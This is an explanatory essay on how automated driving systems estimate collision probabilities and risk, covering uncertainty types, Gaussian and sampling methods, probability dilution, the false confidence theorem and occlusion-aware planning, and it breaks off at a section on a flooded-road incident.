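# Uncertainty in autonomous vehicle risk estimates: why a car may be unable to estimate a collision probability, and how it should act when it cannot

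## What a collision probability is, and what it means to lack one

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving of a vehicle within set conditions, such as on mapped city streets in fair weather. Throughout a trip, the software repeats a short cycle in which it takes in sensor data, works out what surrounds the vehicle, forecasts where other road users will go, compares possible paths, and sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Many designs compare paths partly by collision probability, which is the chance that the car hits something within the next few seconds if it follows a given path. Sometimes the evidence supports only a range for this probability, or no estimate at all.

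### One driving cycle

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as four modules in sequence: perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception detects and classifies objects, marks out the drivable area, and estimates the position and speed of everything that moves. Most driverless cars use several kinds of sensor for this. Waymo, the American operator of driverless taxis, explains what each one does in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies three-dimensional shape, cameras supply the colours of traffic lights and the text of signs, and radar supplies velocity and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. The software must also track objects by matching, for example, the pedestrian in this instant's data to the pedestrian in the last instant's. Without that match,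 the car has no record of how the pedestrian has moved from which to forecast where they will go.

Prediction then extends each track several seconds ahead. A single forecast path per road user is rarely enough. Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertainty*, give the example of a junction where an automated car meets two human drivers. One may turn left or go straight, and the other may yield or turn across the car's path. Each intention gives a separate forecast, and each forecast includes a spread of positions, because two drivers turning left will differ in speed and line.

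The collision probability usually enters at the planning stage. *Predictive Risk Analysis and Safe Trajectory Planning for Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* (2025) describes a planner that uses risk values to choose both the car's path and its speed. The planner draws several candidate curves along the road ahead and cuts each into slices. The highest risk value in a slice sets a desired speed for that slice, and the slowest slice sets the speed for the whole curve. The planner then picks the curve with the highest speed. Other planners set a limit on the collision probability and reject any path that exceeds it. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) includes this approach, called chance-constrained planning, in its review of earlier methods. Control, the last module, turns the chosen path into steering angle, throttle and braking.

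Newer systems blur these boundaries. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes the change to brittle interfaces, since a perception module can score well on detection while its output does little for the planner, and a prediction module can produce futures that the planner cannot use. Developers therefore train the parts together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model that predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's own trajectories. According to Waymo, a separate onboard layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Neither of the company's two accounts mentions a collision probability, so we should not assume that every driverless car calculates one. But a learned planner still has to prefer one path to another, and that preference can be based on thin evidence,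 just as an explicit probability can.

### From probability to risk

The definition is short. Take one other road user, and let *y* stand for its position and heading relative to the car at some future moment. The software does not know *y* exactly, so it works with a probability density *p*(*y*), which is high where the other road user is likely to be and low elsewhere. Let *A* be the set of all positions and headings at which the two bodies overlap. The collision probability at that moment is the share of the density that falls inside *A*:

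P(collision) = ∫_A p(y) dy

Risk adds the question of how bad the collision would be. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define it as the expected severity of a collision. With *z* standing for position, heading and speed together, *B* for the collision cases and *s*(*z*) for the severity of each, the risk is

R = ∫_B s(z) p(z) dz

If every collision on a given path were equally severe, *s* would be a constant and the path's risk would be severity multiplied by probability. Suppose one path has a 10% chance of hitting an empty plastic bin, with severity 1, and another has a 1% chance of hitting a cyclist, with severity 100. The risks are 0.1 and 1, so the second path has ten times the risk despite its lower collision probability.

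Researchers calculate risk from different factors. In *Towards a Quantitative "Safety" Metric for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Tejada and Legius include the car's ability to avoid a hazard. They define risk over the next *T* seconds as the probability of a hazard, times the probability that the car cannot avoid it, times the probability of severe injury or death if it happens. If a hazard has a probability of 0.02, the car has a 0.9 chance of avoiding it, and the chance of severe injury or death is 0.3, the risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.0006. The formula treats the hazard and the car's ability to avoid it as independent. Tejada and Legius concede that this is a first approximation, since a car that is better at avoiding hazards also meets fewer of them.

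A risk estimate also depends on whose harm it counts. A collision between a car and a cyclist is far worse for the cyclist, but a planner that minimises only its own car's risk does not account for the cyclist's harm. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) simulated 683 traffic scenarios with planners that added up predicted risk over a short horizon. Compared with a planner that considered only its own car, one that balanced everyone's risk raised the risk to its own car by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The simulations used hand-set levels for how uncertain the other road users were about the car. They still show that "the risk of this path" has no single value until somebody has chosen a severity scale and the people it applies to.

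All of these formulas need the density *p*, which exists only because knowledge is incomplete. If the software could predict exactly where everyone would be, each path would either end in a collision or not, so its collision probability would be 1 or 0.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from real variation in the world. At a given junction, perhaps seven in ten drivers yield to a car coming from the right. Ten years of recordings would establish that share very precisely, but they wouldn't show what the next driver will do. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that better data or better models could reduce. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a prediction model trained in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left, that then has to forecast traffic in the Netherlands, where they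 drive on the right. The problem is that the model wasn't trained on Dutch drivers, not that they are more erratic than British ones, so Dutch data would fix it.

The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse in practice because a prediction model can estimate the first without estimating the second. For example, a model may give a 0.7 probability that a driver yields, which looks like a plausible account of how drivers vary. But that figure may be wrong for the particular country, junction or weather, and Cooke and colleagues point out that many prediction methods provide no information about whether it is.

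The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what the sensors can measure. A camera that could read the other driver's gaze might make some of the variation among drivers predictable. The economist Frank Knight saw the same difficulty in dice. He reasoned that if nature is uniform, dice made alike and thrown alike must fall alike, and no probability remains. For a car, a workable definition of aleatory uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain after any amount of further data of the kind the car collects.

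### Three states of knowledge

It is tempting to think that a car either has an estimate or lacks one. A three-way division is more useful.

- **A known probability.** The evidence supports one figure, or a band so narrow that no choice would turn on its width.
- **A known range.** The evidence supports a lower and an upper limit, say 0.01 and 0.30, and does not favour any figure between them.
- **Ignorance.** The evidence supports no limits narrower than 0 and 1.

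Formal notations exist for all three, but the idea behind the division is older than most of them. It is usually traced to Knight's 1921 book on the origin of business profit, *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. Knight complained that people used the word "risk" both for "a quantity susceptible of measurement" and for something that nobody can measure. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind, which he wrote was "not in effect an uncertainty at all", and reserved "uncertainty" for the other. For example, a champagne maker who knows what share of bottles will burst faces only a risk in this sense, and can enter the loss as a fixed cost.

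Knight and the engineers use "risk" differently. For Knight, it means that the probabilities are known, regardless of how severe the outcome is, while the risk of a path, as defined above, is probability multiplied by severity. From here on, "risk" has the engineering sense, and "ignorance" means the extreme case of what Knight called uncertainty.

The book's seventh chapter has an example that fits the three states almost exactly. An urn holds red and black balls. Someone who has counted them and found three red for every black knows that the chance of drawing red is 0.75. Someone who has looked into the urn without counting can only estimate the chance. Perhaps the glance supports "more red than black", which is a range from one half upwards. Someone who has heard only that both colours are present knows only that the chance is neither 0 nor 1. Knight observes that if this last person has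 to bet, he must act as though the chances were equal. He will write down 0.5, the same figure as someone who has counted equal numbers of each colour, even though he knows less about the urn.

Knight argued that a person's confidence in a judgement of any kind has the same form as a probability, "a ratio, expressed by a proper fraction", although it is not based on a group of similar cases. A real probability requires such a group, for example many fires in similar buildings or many throws of one die. In his view, a decision to enlarge a factory has no such group, because each case is too unlike the others to be counted with them.

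The three states are positions on a scale. Knight wrote that all gradations exist between a uniform class of cases and a unique judgement, and that the pure extremes probably never occur. This fits road traffic, where even well-recorded situations differ in light, weather and local habit. Cooke and colleagues, who apply Knight's distinction to automated vehicles, note that the probabilities used in traffic are themselves estimated and learned. The three states matter because a decision method that works at one position on the scale can fail at another.

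### An unidentified shape in the road

Suppose a car is travelling along a city street at 12 metres per second, about 43 km/h, when its lidar detects a low shape in the lane 40 metres ahead. The camera image is too ambiguous for the classifier to identify the shape. At its current speed, the car will reach it in 3.3 seconds. The car can keep its speed, slow down, or stop. The shape could be steam from a drain or a drifting bag, which the car could drive through without harm, or it could be a lump of concrete or a person who has fallen. Here "collision" means striking something solid, so the collision probability if the car keeps its speed is the probability that the shape is solid and will still be in the lane when the car arrives.

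Suppose first that the operator has records of 10,000 earlier encounters with similar returns, on similar streets in similar light, and that in 200 of them the shape proved solid and stayed put. The car still cannot tell what this particular shape is, but it can estimate the probability of a collision if it continues as 0.02. The sampling error is about 0.003 either way, which is unlikely to affect the decision.

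Now suppose the earlier cases give a probability of 1% when grouped by the size of the shape and 30% when grouped by time of day, and nothing in the data shows which grouping fits the present case. The evidence then supports a range from 1% to 30%. At the low end, the shape is probably steam; at the high end, the car is approaching something solid nearly one time in three. Reporting the midpoint would add information that the records do not contain.

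In the last version, the system has no record of anything resembling the shape, so any probability from 0 to 1 is consistent with what it has learned. The shape could be a bag or a person, so the severity of a collision is just as uncertain, and the system has no usable value for the risk either.

The software could output 0.02 in all three versions, so a number in the planner's input is not proof that the car is in the first situation.

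The car also needs to estimate the risks of slowing and stopping. If it brakes hard, a vehicle close behind may hit it, and the evidence about that driver can be good or poor regardless of how good the evidence about the shape is. Slowing also gives the car time to take more sensor readings at shorter range, which may change what it knows before it arrives.

The car cannot abstain. Knight's manufacturer, unsure about a new factory, can put off the decision for a year while the old factory keeps running. At 12 metres per second, and with an assumed ten cycles per second, the car covers 1.2 metres in each cycle and has about 33 cycles before it reaches the shape. Each cycle ends in some command to the brakes, throttle and steering, because if the planner issues no new command, the old one stays in force and the car keeps moving. Calculating for longer does not solve the problem. Cooke and colleagues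 remark that a planner that weighed every possible movement of the crowd at Tokyo's Shibuya crossing might need hours, and by then its answer would be out of date.

Knight accepted that a person may act on a judgement that rests on mere ignorance "if it is the best that can be had". For software, an engineer has to make that judgement before the trip begins, by writing code that handles a missing estimate. Otherwise, the car's response depends on an accident of how the program was written. For example, if the program stores an empty risk value as zero, a planner that sets speed from risk would treat the road as clear.

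## How the car computes the number, and how poor data can make it look safe

A risk value can also be close to zero when no input is missing, because the usual calculation turns poor position data into a low collision probability. To evaluate the collision integral, some planners use a formula for a bell-shaped error, some simulate many futures and count the collisions, and some add up the weighted paths that a learned predictor supplies.

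### Integrating a bell-shaped error

Suppose a car needs the probability that it will hit a cyclist a few seconds from now. Its tracking software estimates where the cyclist will be relative to the car. It also supplies a covariance matrix, which describes how large the error tends to be in each direction and how the errors are correlated. The car's own future position is uncertain too. If the errors in the cyclist's and car's positions are independent, their variances add, so standard errors of 0.6 m and 0.8 m combine to give 1 m.

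The planner then treats the true relative position as Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve centred on the best estimate. To keep the geometry simple, replace each body with a disc, and let *R* be the sum of the two radii. The bodies overlap whenever their centres are less than *R* apart, so *A*, the region of overlap, is itself a disc of radius *R*. With a standard error of *S* in each direction and a best estimate *ŷ*, the probability is

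P = (1 / 2πS²) ∫_{‖y‖≤R} exp(−‖y − ŷ‖² / 2S²) dy

If the best estimate is a direct hit, *ŷ* is zero and the integral reduces to P = 1 − exp(−R²/(2S²)). Otherwise, a computer evaluates the integral numerically. Satellite operators use the same integral to judge whether two objects in orbit will collide. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, trace that use to work for the Space Shuttle in 1992 and say the integral takes less than a thousandth of a second to compute.

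The calculation's speed depends on assuming that position and motion errors are Gaussian. Kibalov and Shipitko (2020) remark in *Safe Speed Control and Collision Probability Estimation Under Ego-Pose Uncertainty* that real errors rarely are. The integral also covers only a single moment, and a planner that added up the values for successive moments would count the same collision several times. One remedy they describe is to discard, at each time step, the positions in which the car has already hit something, and fit a new Gaussian to the rest.

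### Simulating futures and counting collisions

Sampling avoids both difficulties. The software draws a possible future for everything near the car, moves the car along its candidate path, and records whether the car collides with anything. After *n* repetitions, the estimate is the number of collisions divided by *n*. The method works with any shape of error, but it requires many draws and a model to draw the futures from.

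The number of samples limits how small a collision probability the car can estimate. Suppose 1,000 samples contain no collision. If the true probability were *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.003. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.003, and recording the probability as zero would overstate the evidence. A thousand samples are also too few to rank safe-looking paths reliably. A path with a true collision probability of 0.001 will show no collisions in 1,000 samples more than a third of the time, and will then look identical to a path that is a hundred times safer.

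Measuring rare events takes far more samples. With n samples and a collision probability of p, the relative standard error of the estimate is √((1 − p)/(np)). For a one-in-a-million event, reducing this error to 10% takes about 100 million samples. Those samples would contain about 100 collisions, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. A planner that compares dozens of paths ten times a second can't run nearly that many. Engineers can reduce the number by sampling dangerous futures more often than they would occur and correcting the count afterwards, but they have to know in advance which futures are dangerous.

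None of these bounds accounts for errors in the model. If the model never generates a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, the estimate will leave out that risk even with a hundred million samples.

### Weighting the predicted paths

A learned predictor commonly attaches a weight to each path that it forecasts for a road user. If path *k* has weight *w_k* and the collision probability along it is *P_k*, the total is

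P = Σ w_k P_k

Suppose a driver at a junction may go straight on or turn across the car's path, and the predictor gives these weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the collision probability is 0.001 when the driver goes straight and 0.4 when the driver turns, the total is 0.121, nearly all of it from the turn. If the predictor had given the turn a weight of 0.02, the total would have been 0.009. The geometry is the same in both calculations, so the estimate is only as reliable as the weights, which depend on the traffic the predictor was trained on.

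Kibalov and Shipitko apply the same sum to a car's uncertainty about its own position. Their localisation software keeps many weighted guesses about where the vehicle is. For fixed obstacles, the planner shifts the predicted path onto each guess, checks it against the map, and adds up the weights of the guesses that lead to a collision. Shifting the vehicle and its path together makes no difference for moving obstacles, because the sensors measure them relative to the vehicle. For these, the planner works out how the vehicle would steer if each guess were its position estimate, and checks those paths for collisions.

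The planner combines the results as P = 1 − (1 − P_static)(1 − P_dynamic). This formula treats the two kinds of collision as independent, although both depend on the same estimates of the vehicle's position. Finally, the planner looks for the highest speed at which P stays below a threshold, which can fall as speed rises.

### Probability dilution

The table shows how the collision probability from the Gaussian formula, with R = 1.5 m, changes as the position error grows. It covers two best estimates, a direct hit and a miss with the centres 6 m apart.

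| Error S in each direction | Best estimate: direct hit | Best estimate: 6 m apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.675 | 0.000002 |
| 5 m | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| 15 m | 0.005 | 0.005 |

In every row of the first column, the best estimate is a direct hit, yet the probability falls from about two in three to one in two hundred as the error grows. The region in which the bodies overlap stays the same size while the bell curve spreads over a larger area, so less of the curve lies inside the region. In two dimensions, tripling the error cuts the probability to about a ninth. This fall in the computed probability as position data get worse is called probability dilution. An error of 15 m is plausible for a forecast, since an error of 3 m/s in another road user's speed grows to 15 m in five seconds.

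The probability in the second column rises and then falls as the error grows. With good data, the car can be confident of a 6 m gap. With more error, a collision becomes a real possibility, and the probability peaks at about 0.023 when *S* is 4.2 m. By 15 m, the car can barely tell a predicted hit from a predicted miss using the data.

Hejduk and colleagues, who work on collision avoidance for NASA, call the low values on the accurate side "robust" and those on the inaccurate side "diluted". They compare the two with cars in a large car park. If you know that two cars are at opposite ends, they are not side by side. If you know only that both are parked there, they are still unlikely to be side by side, but only because most pairs of spaces are far apart.

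Dilution matters most to a planner that acts only above a fixed threshold. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, give an approximation for the share of true direct hits that such a planner would catch. With threshold *T* and equal errors in both directions, the share is 1 − 2TS²/R², or zero if that is negative. For the car, with a threshold of 0.01, this gives 78% at S = 5 m and 11% at S = 10 m. Above about 10.6 m the planner catches none, because no best estimate can produce a probability as high as 0.01. For satellites, at NASA's usual threshold of one in 10,000, Morris and colleagues calculated average detection rates of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.39 for three spacecraft, using records from 2021 to 2024.

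Whether a low collision probability is a mistake depends on why the cyclist's predicted position is spread out. If the cyclist is weaving unpredictably, the spread is aleatory, and the chance of the cyclist being at one exact spot in five seconds really is small. If the cyclist is riding steadily and the radar is noisy, the spread is epistemic, and the noise lowers the computed probability without changing the cyclist's path. The covariance matrix usually adds the two kinds of spread together, so a planner that receives only the matrix can't separate them.

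### The false confidence theorem

The usual derivation of the Gaussian formula has a gap. Engineers know how a sensor's estimates scatter around a fixed true position, but the collision probability requires the reverse, the distribution of true positions given one estimate. Morris and colleagues explain that Bayes' theorem gets from one to the other only with a prior, which is a distribution for the true position before any measurement. The standard formula follows if the prior treats every relative position as equally likely. Over an unlimited plane, that prior puts infinitely more weight outside the collision region than inside it, which amounts to near-certainty that nothing will collide. That near-certainty stays mostly intact unless the data are good enough to overcome it.

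Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, argued that dilution is a special case of a broader problem they called false confidence. In the satellite calculation, larger measurement errors lowered the computed probability of collision. Because the probabilities of collision and safety must sum to one, the probability of safety rose, with no evidence behind it except that the tracking was bad. They proved that false confidence does not depend on satellites or Gaussian errors.

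The theorem concerns repeated measurements of a fixed unknown quantity. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) explains that, for any level of belief short of certainty and any frequency short of always, some set of values excludes the truth yet receives at least that much belief at least that often. For example, some such set receives at least 99% belief in at least 95% of data sets. This happens because the posterior distribution (the one that Bayes' theorem produces from the data) usually places very little probability inside a small enough region around the true value. The values outside that region then receive nearly all the belief, although the truth lies inside it. The result holds for any method that expresses lack of knowledge as ordinary probabilities.

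This result guarantees only that some false claim will receive high belief, and that claim may be one nobody cares about, such as "the distance is not within a millimetre of 2 m". The satellite case is troubling because "no collision" is the claim that matters, and the collision region is small compared with the error.

As a remedy, Balch and colleagues proposed that the operator draw an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position, using a method that captures the true position at a known rate, and manoeuvre if the ellipsoids overlap at closest approach. A car can apply the same idea by drawing a single region for the relative position and acting if it touches the collision disc. A 95% region misses the true position in 5% of cases. When a collision is coming, the true position is inside the disc, so any region that contains it must touch the disc. The rule therefore overlooks at most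 5% of collisions, however bad the data are.

The drawback is that the car reacts to objects farther away as the error grows. For a Gaussian error that is equal in both directions, the 95% region is a circle with a radius of 2.45*S*. At S = 1 m, the car would react to anything with an estimated position within about 4 m. At S = 15 m, it would react to anything within about 38 m, which on a city street could be nearly everything in view.

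### Can a different kind of distribution fix it?

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agreed about the problem and proposed a different solution. A confidence distribution looks like a Bayesian posterior, but intervals read from it must, over the long run, contain the true value as often as their stated level. They built one directly for the distance between two satellites, instead of first finding a distribution for each coordinate.

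They then simulated two satellites that only just collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2.00, and drew 100,000 sets of measurements at each noise level. As noise increased, the Bayesian method gave a higher and higher confidence in a miss. The confidence distribution wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only 5% of the data sets, and its average confidence stayed near 50%. In one example, with an estimated distance of 5.00 and an error of 2.50, the confidence distribution gave 0.222 for a collision, while the Bayesian formula gives about 0.05 for the same data.

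That figure of 0.222 is the probability of an estimated distance at least as large as the observed one if the satellites were exactly 2.00 apart. It is easy to misread as the chance of a collision. In the car example with a direct-hit estimate, this confidence is 1 at every value of *S*, because no data could fit a collision better. A planner couldn't multiply it by severity to get a risk. Morris and colleagues make the same point about a p-value for a direct hit, a related measure that is calculated by assuming a collision and so measures how well the data agree with one.

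Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, answered that the theorem also applies to confidence distributions. In their counterexample, the true distance is 2, but the confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. A confidence distribution's guarantee covers only one-sided claims, such as "the distance is less than *R*". They concede that a satellite operator needs exactly that claim, so the proposal still works for the collision question. They prefer degrees of belief that need not sum to one, so that weak data can leave both "collision" and "no collision" poorly supported. Belief functions are one way to write these degrees of belief.

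But a method can avoid the problem the theorem describes and still suffer from dilution. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) separates the two problems and finds that the belief Martin and colleagues would assign to a collision still shrinks towards zero as noise grows. The improvement is that belief in "no collision" does not rise as a result. A planner that uses only the belief in a collision, and brakes when it exceeds a threshold, would therefore not benefit from this improvement.

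### The Bayesian reply

Some Bayesians deny that this is a problem. Commenters on *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argue that a low probability is the right answer when evidence is lacking, just as someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers can still be confident of not winning. They say two badly tracked satellites will probably miss each other because satellites are small and space is large, and that a random manoeuvre is as likely to cause a collision as to prevent one. One commenter adds that a Bayesian does not feel safer when a sensor starts giving noisy readings, because the earlier, better readings still count. If those indicated a collision, the estimated probability keeps rising, but more slowly.

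This reply holds whenever the prior matches how often collisions occur. A computed probability of 0.005 would then mean that about five in a thousand cases with similar data end in a collision. The flat prior lacks this support because nobody derived it from how satellites or cyclists are actually distributed. Martin (2019) agrees in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* that anyone with genuine prior information should use it, so the dispute is mostly about what to do without such information.

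That information is hard to get. Morris and colleagues tried to fit a prior to records of the Hubble Space Telescope's close approaches, and the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their implementation. In these records, as in driving logs, most encounters are wide misses, and few are at the near-zero distances where the prior matters most.

The two camps disagree less about what to do than their arguments suggest. One of the LessWrong commenters points out that no system can control a distance more precisely than it can measure it. If tracking is accurate only to 100 m, the operator has to avoid approaches within about 100 m and accept that most of the manoeuvres will be unnecessary, which is close to the overlap rule.

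### What satellite operators do

NASA's analysts rejected the overlap rule because it would require too many manoeuvres. Hejduk and colleagues tested it on about 11,000 close approaches by twelve spacecraft. Two days before closest approach, the ordinary probability rule triggered action in 48 cases and the overlap rule, with a 95% region, in 364. Across the three decision times they tried, the overlap rule triggered action 6.4 to 10.2 times as often. They also tried a compromise that shrinks the error until the probability peaks and acts on that peak, which roughly doubled the number of manoeuvres. The p-value rule that Morris and colleagues examined would catch 99.99% of direct hits at a threshold of one in 10,000, but would require about eight times as many manoeuvres.

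Hejduk and colleagues therefore recommended treating a diluted probability like any other. They thought the operator should move the satellite only if the data justify it, since manoeuvres carry risks and interrupt scientific work. They added that about 95% of the debris that could destroy a spacecraft is too small to track, so operators already accept far more risk from that debris than from the diluted cases. Five years later, in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Hejduk and Snow (2024) complained that many proposed replacements had still not been developed beyond theory.

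Little of this defence applies to cars. A car does not face so many untrackable objects that missing one more hazard would make a negligible difference. It can also ease off for a second and measure again, whereas a satellite operator must commit to a manoeuvre perhaps two days ahead. The warning about false alarms does apply, because braking has its own risks.

### Does dilution happen on roads?

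The measurements of dilution described above all come from satellites. Dilution in road vehicles follows from the same mathematics, but none of these works documents a car that drove into danger because of it. If a chance-constrained planner with a limit of 0.01 used the Gaussian formula with S = 15 m, it would accept the path towards the cyclist. The planner in *Predictive Risk Analysis and Safe Trajectory Planning for Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* sets speed from risk, so it would go faster as its data got worse if its risk values came from the same integral.

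Road geometry weakens the effect. If a stopped vehicle is known to be in the car's lane and only its distance ahead at a given moment is uncertain, the error spreads along a line instead of over a plane. With the same *R* and a direct-hit estimate, the probability at S = 15 m is 0.08, sixteen times the two-dimensional value. The probability over the whole path is higher still, because a car that stays in the lane must reach the stopped vehicle at some point. A planner that simulates the whole drive will therefore count the collision in almost every sample, but one that checks only separate moments can miss this higher probability.

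Near walls, poor data can even raise the probability. Kibalov and Shipitko tested their planner against fixed obstacles on a car-like robot with a top speed of 4 m/s. The robot slowed where its position estimate was poor, beside walls, and before turns and narrow entrances, then sped up once the estimate improved. In a narrow gap, the best estimate has the robot passing safely between solid obstacles, so a wider spread of guesses puts more of them into a wall. Poor data can make a collision look unlikely when a small object is in open space and the error is large in every direction, as with a pedestrian whom the sensors have barely detected on a wide, empty road.

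## Why an estimate goes missing

Probability dilution requires a position estimate, even a poor one. A car can also lack an input to the collision calculation altogether, for example because a van hides the pavement or no sensor measures the depth of a puddle. The table sorts these gaps by the stage of the driving cycle where they occur.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Missing quantity | Common substitute |
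|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | An object blocks the view of part of the road | Whether anyone is there, and how fast they are moving | Empty road, or assumed traffic |
| Sensing | No sensor measures a physical property | Water depth or tyre grip | A fixed value, or a rule about where the car may drive |
| Sensing | A sensor fails | Whatever that sensor supplied | The last reading, the other sensors, or a human driver |
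| Perception | An object fits no known class | How that kind of object moves | A catch-all class with a default motion |
| Perception | The software loses track of an object | Its speed and direction | A new track with no history |
| Prediction | A person's intention is unclear | Which way they will go | A typical goal, or weights learned from other people |
| Planning | The calculation finishes late | The current collision probability | The previous plan |

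To the planner, a speed of zero looks the same whether a sensor measured it or a programmer chose it as the default.

### Hidden road

Occlusion occurs when an object blocks the sensors' view. The car can work out which parts of the road are hidden, but not whether anyone is in them. If the software forecasts only the objects it has detected, it in effect treats the hidden road as empty.

An early alternative was to fill the hidden road with imaginary traffic. In *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2018) used a map to find the hidden stretches of each lane and scattered thousands of points along them at random. Each point represented a possible vehicle with a random speed between 0 and 12 m/s. The software projected each point 1.5 seconds ahead at constant speed, then shifted it sideways by a random amount to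 allow for the vehicle's width and its position in the lane. Points that landed near the car's own future position added to a penalty. The planner chose an acceleration by weighing this penalty against another for departing from the car's desired speed.

Yu and colleagues simulated left turns at 73 junctions mapped around Ann Arbor, Michigan, with buildings close to the road and five other vehicles in each scene. The median collision rate across the junctions was 5.40% when the planner ignored the hidden lanes and 1.45% when it planned for imaginary traffic in them. With the imaginary traffic, the car slowed before a blind corner even when nobody was coming.

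The penalty depends heavily on the programmers' assumptions. Yu and colleagues spread positions and speeds evenly because they assumed no prior knowledge of either. They also fixed the density at about 33,000 points per 100 m, so a deserted side street gets the same penalty as a busy one. Doubling the density would double the penalty even if nothing on the road changed, which means the penalty is not a probability.

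The assumed speed range and the 1.5-second horizon can also leave a fast car out of the penalty. The fastest imaginary vehicle travels 18 m in that time. A real car 25 m from the meeting point and moving at 20 m/s would arrive in 1.25 seconds, but every imaginary vehicle that started from its position would end at least 7 m short, too far away to add to the penalty. This problem could not appear in the tests because the simulated traffic drove at 4 to 12 m/s, within the assumed range.

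McGill, Rosman and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections*, made the amount of assumed traffic explicit. They divided each lane into short segments. Let *C_i* mean that a car occupies segment *i*, and let *E_i* mean that this car causes an incident if the automated car enters the junction. "Incident" includes near misses and uncomfortably small gaps as well as collisions. The risk *r* is the expected number of incidents, added up over all segments and lanes. When every approaching lane is completely hidden, it reduces to

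r = Σ_l λ_l Σ_i P(E_i | C_i)

Here *λ_l* is the assumed chance that a segment of lane *l* contains a car. If the programmer doubles *λ_l* for every lane, the risk doubles.

In their experiments, McGill and colleagues set this chance to 0.05 and let the car enter only when the risk was below 0.02. Suppose one lane is hidden, and a car in any of its four nearest segments would certainly cause an incident, while a car farther away would not. The risk is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, so the car waits. If the programmer had assumed a chance of 0.004, the risk would have been 0.016 and the car would have gone. McGill and colleagues also chose the threshold partly for convenience, so that the car would not wait indefinitely.

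Unlike the first method, this one could use traffic counts to set *λ_l*. Counts from the same junction at the same time of day would replace the assumed chance with an estimate based on evidence. The assumption also matters less once the car's sensor has a clear view. McGill and colleagues gave their simulated sensor an 85% chance of detecting a car that was there and a 5% chance of reporting one that was not. With those values, a single clear reading with no detection cuts the chance that a segment is occupied from 5% to about 0.8%. Their car therefore edged towards the junction to get a better view before deciding.

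The physical tests were small and used one-tenth-scale model cars. In fully autonomous trials, the risk model completed 77% of 30 turns without contact, and a simpler rule based only on gaps in visible traffic completed 75% of 20. That difference is far too small to show that the risk model was better. The risk model did do better in trials where a person shared control, with 85% against 65% over 20 trials each.

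Later researchers changed how the imaginary road users are generated, but still had to assume something about them. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) called earlier sampling methods inefficient, partly because they did not filter out types of hidden vehicle irrelevant to the car's path. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), the hidden road users are pedestrians who step out from behind a parked truck at random times. The researchers simulated many crossings from different starting positions and speeds, and stored the share that ended safely. While driving, the car looked up that share and slowed if it was below a chosen level.

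With a target of 95% safety, the car passed safely in 98% of 50 simulated trials and took 23.5 seconds. A controller that braked whenever it detected any hidden risk was equally safe but took 31.4 seconds. One collision in 50 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of about 9%, so the trials alone cannot confirm that the car met the 95% target. More importantly, the test pedestrians arrived according to the same distribution that Wang and colleagues used to compute the stored values. The result supports the method's mathematics but provides little evidence of how the method would perform on a street where people arrive differently.

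Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, again sampled the starting positions and speeds of hidden cars uniformly. They then used a generative model trained on real traffic to produce the cars' movements, and steered them towards a conflict with the automated car because ordinary recordings contain few such encounters. They trained a neural network to predict a risk score for each point along the road. In 100 recorded scenes, the minimum time to collision averaged 7.72 seconds for a planner that used the score and 3.59 seconds for one that ignored hidden traffic.

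The score runs from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of such cases end in a collision, because Jia and colleagues deliberately made dangerous hidden cars more common than they are on the road and then rescaled the results. The score can still help a planner decide where to slow down.

*What's Hidden Matters* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of ranking hidden road users by how much their presence would change the car's plan. The ranking can direct attention to the blind spots that matter, but it does not give the probability that anyone is there. Other planners do not need that probability because they allow for every hidden road user who could be there, as in Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova's *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026).

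### Water of unknown depth

A car can also detect a hazard clearly and still lack the measurement it needs. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car drove onto a flooded road during heavy rain in the San Antonio area and the water swept it away, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. Waymo then recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles.

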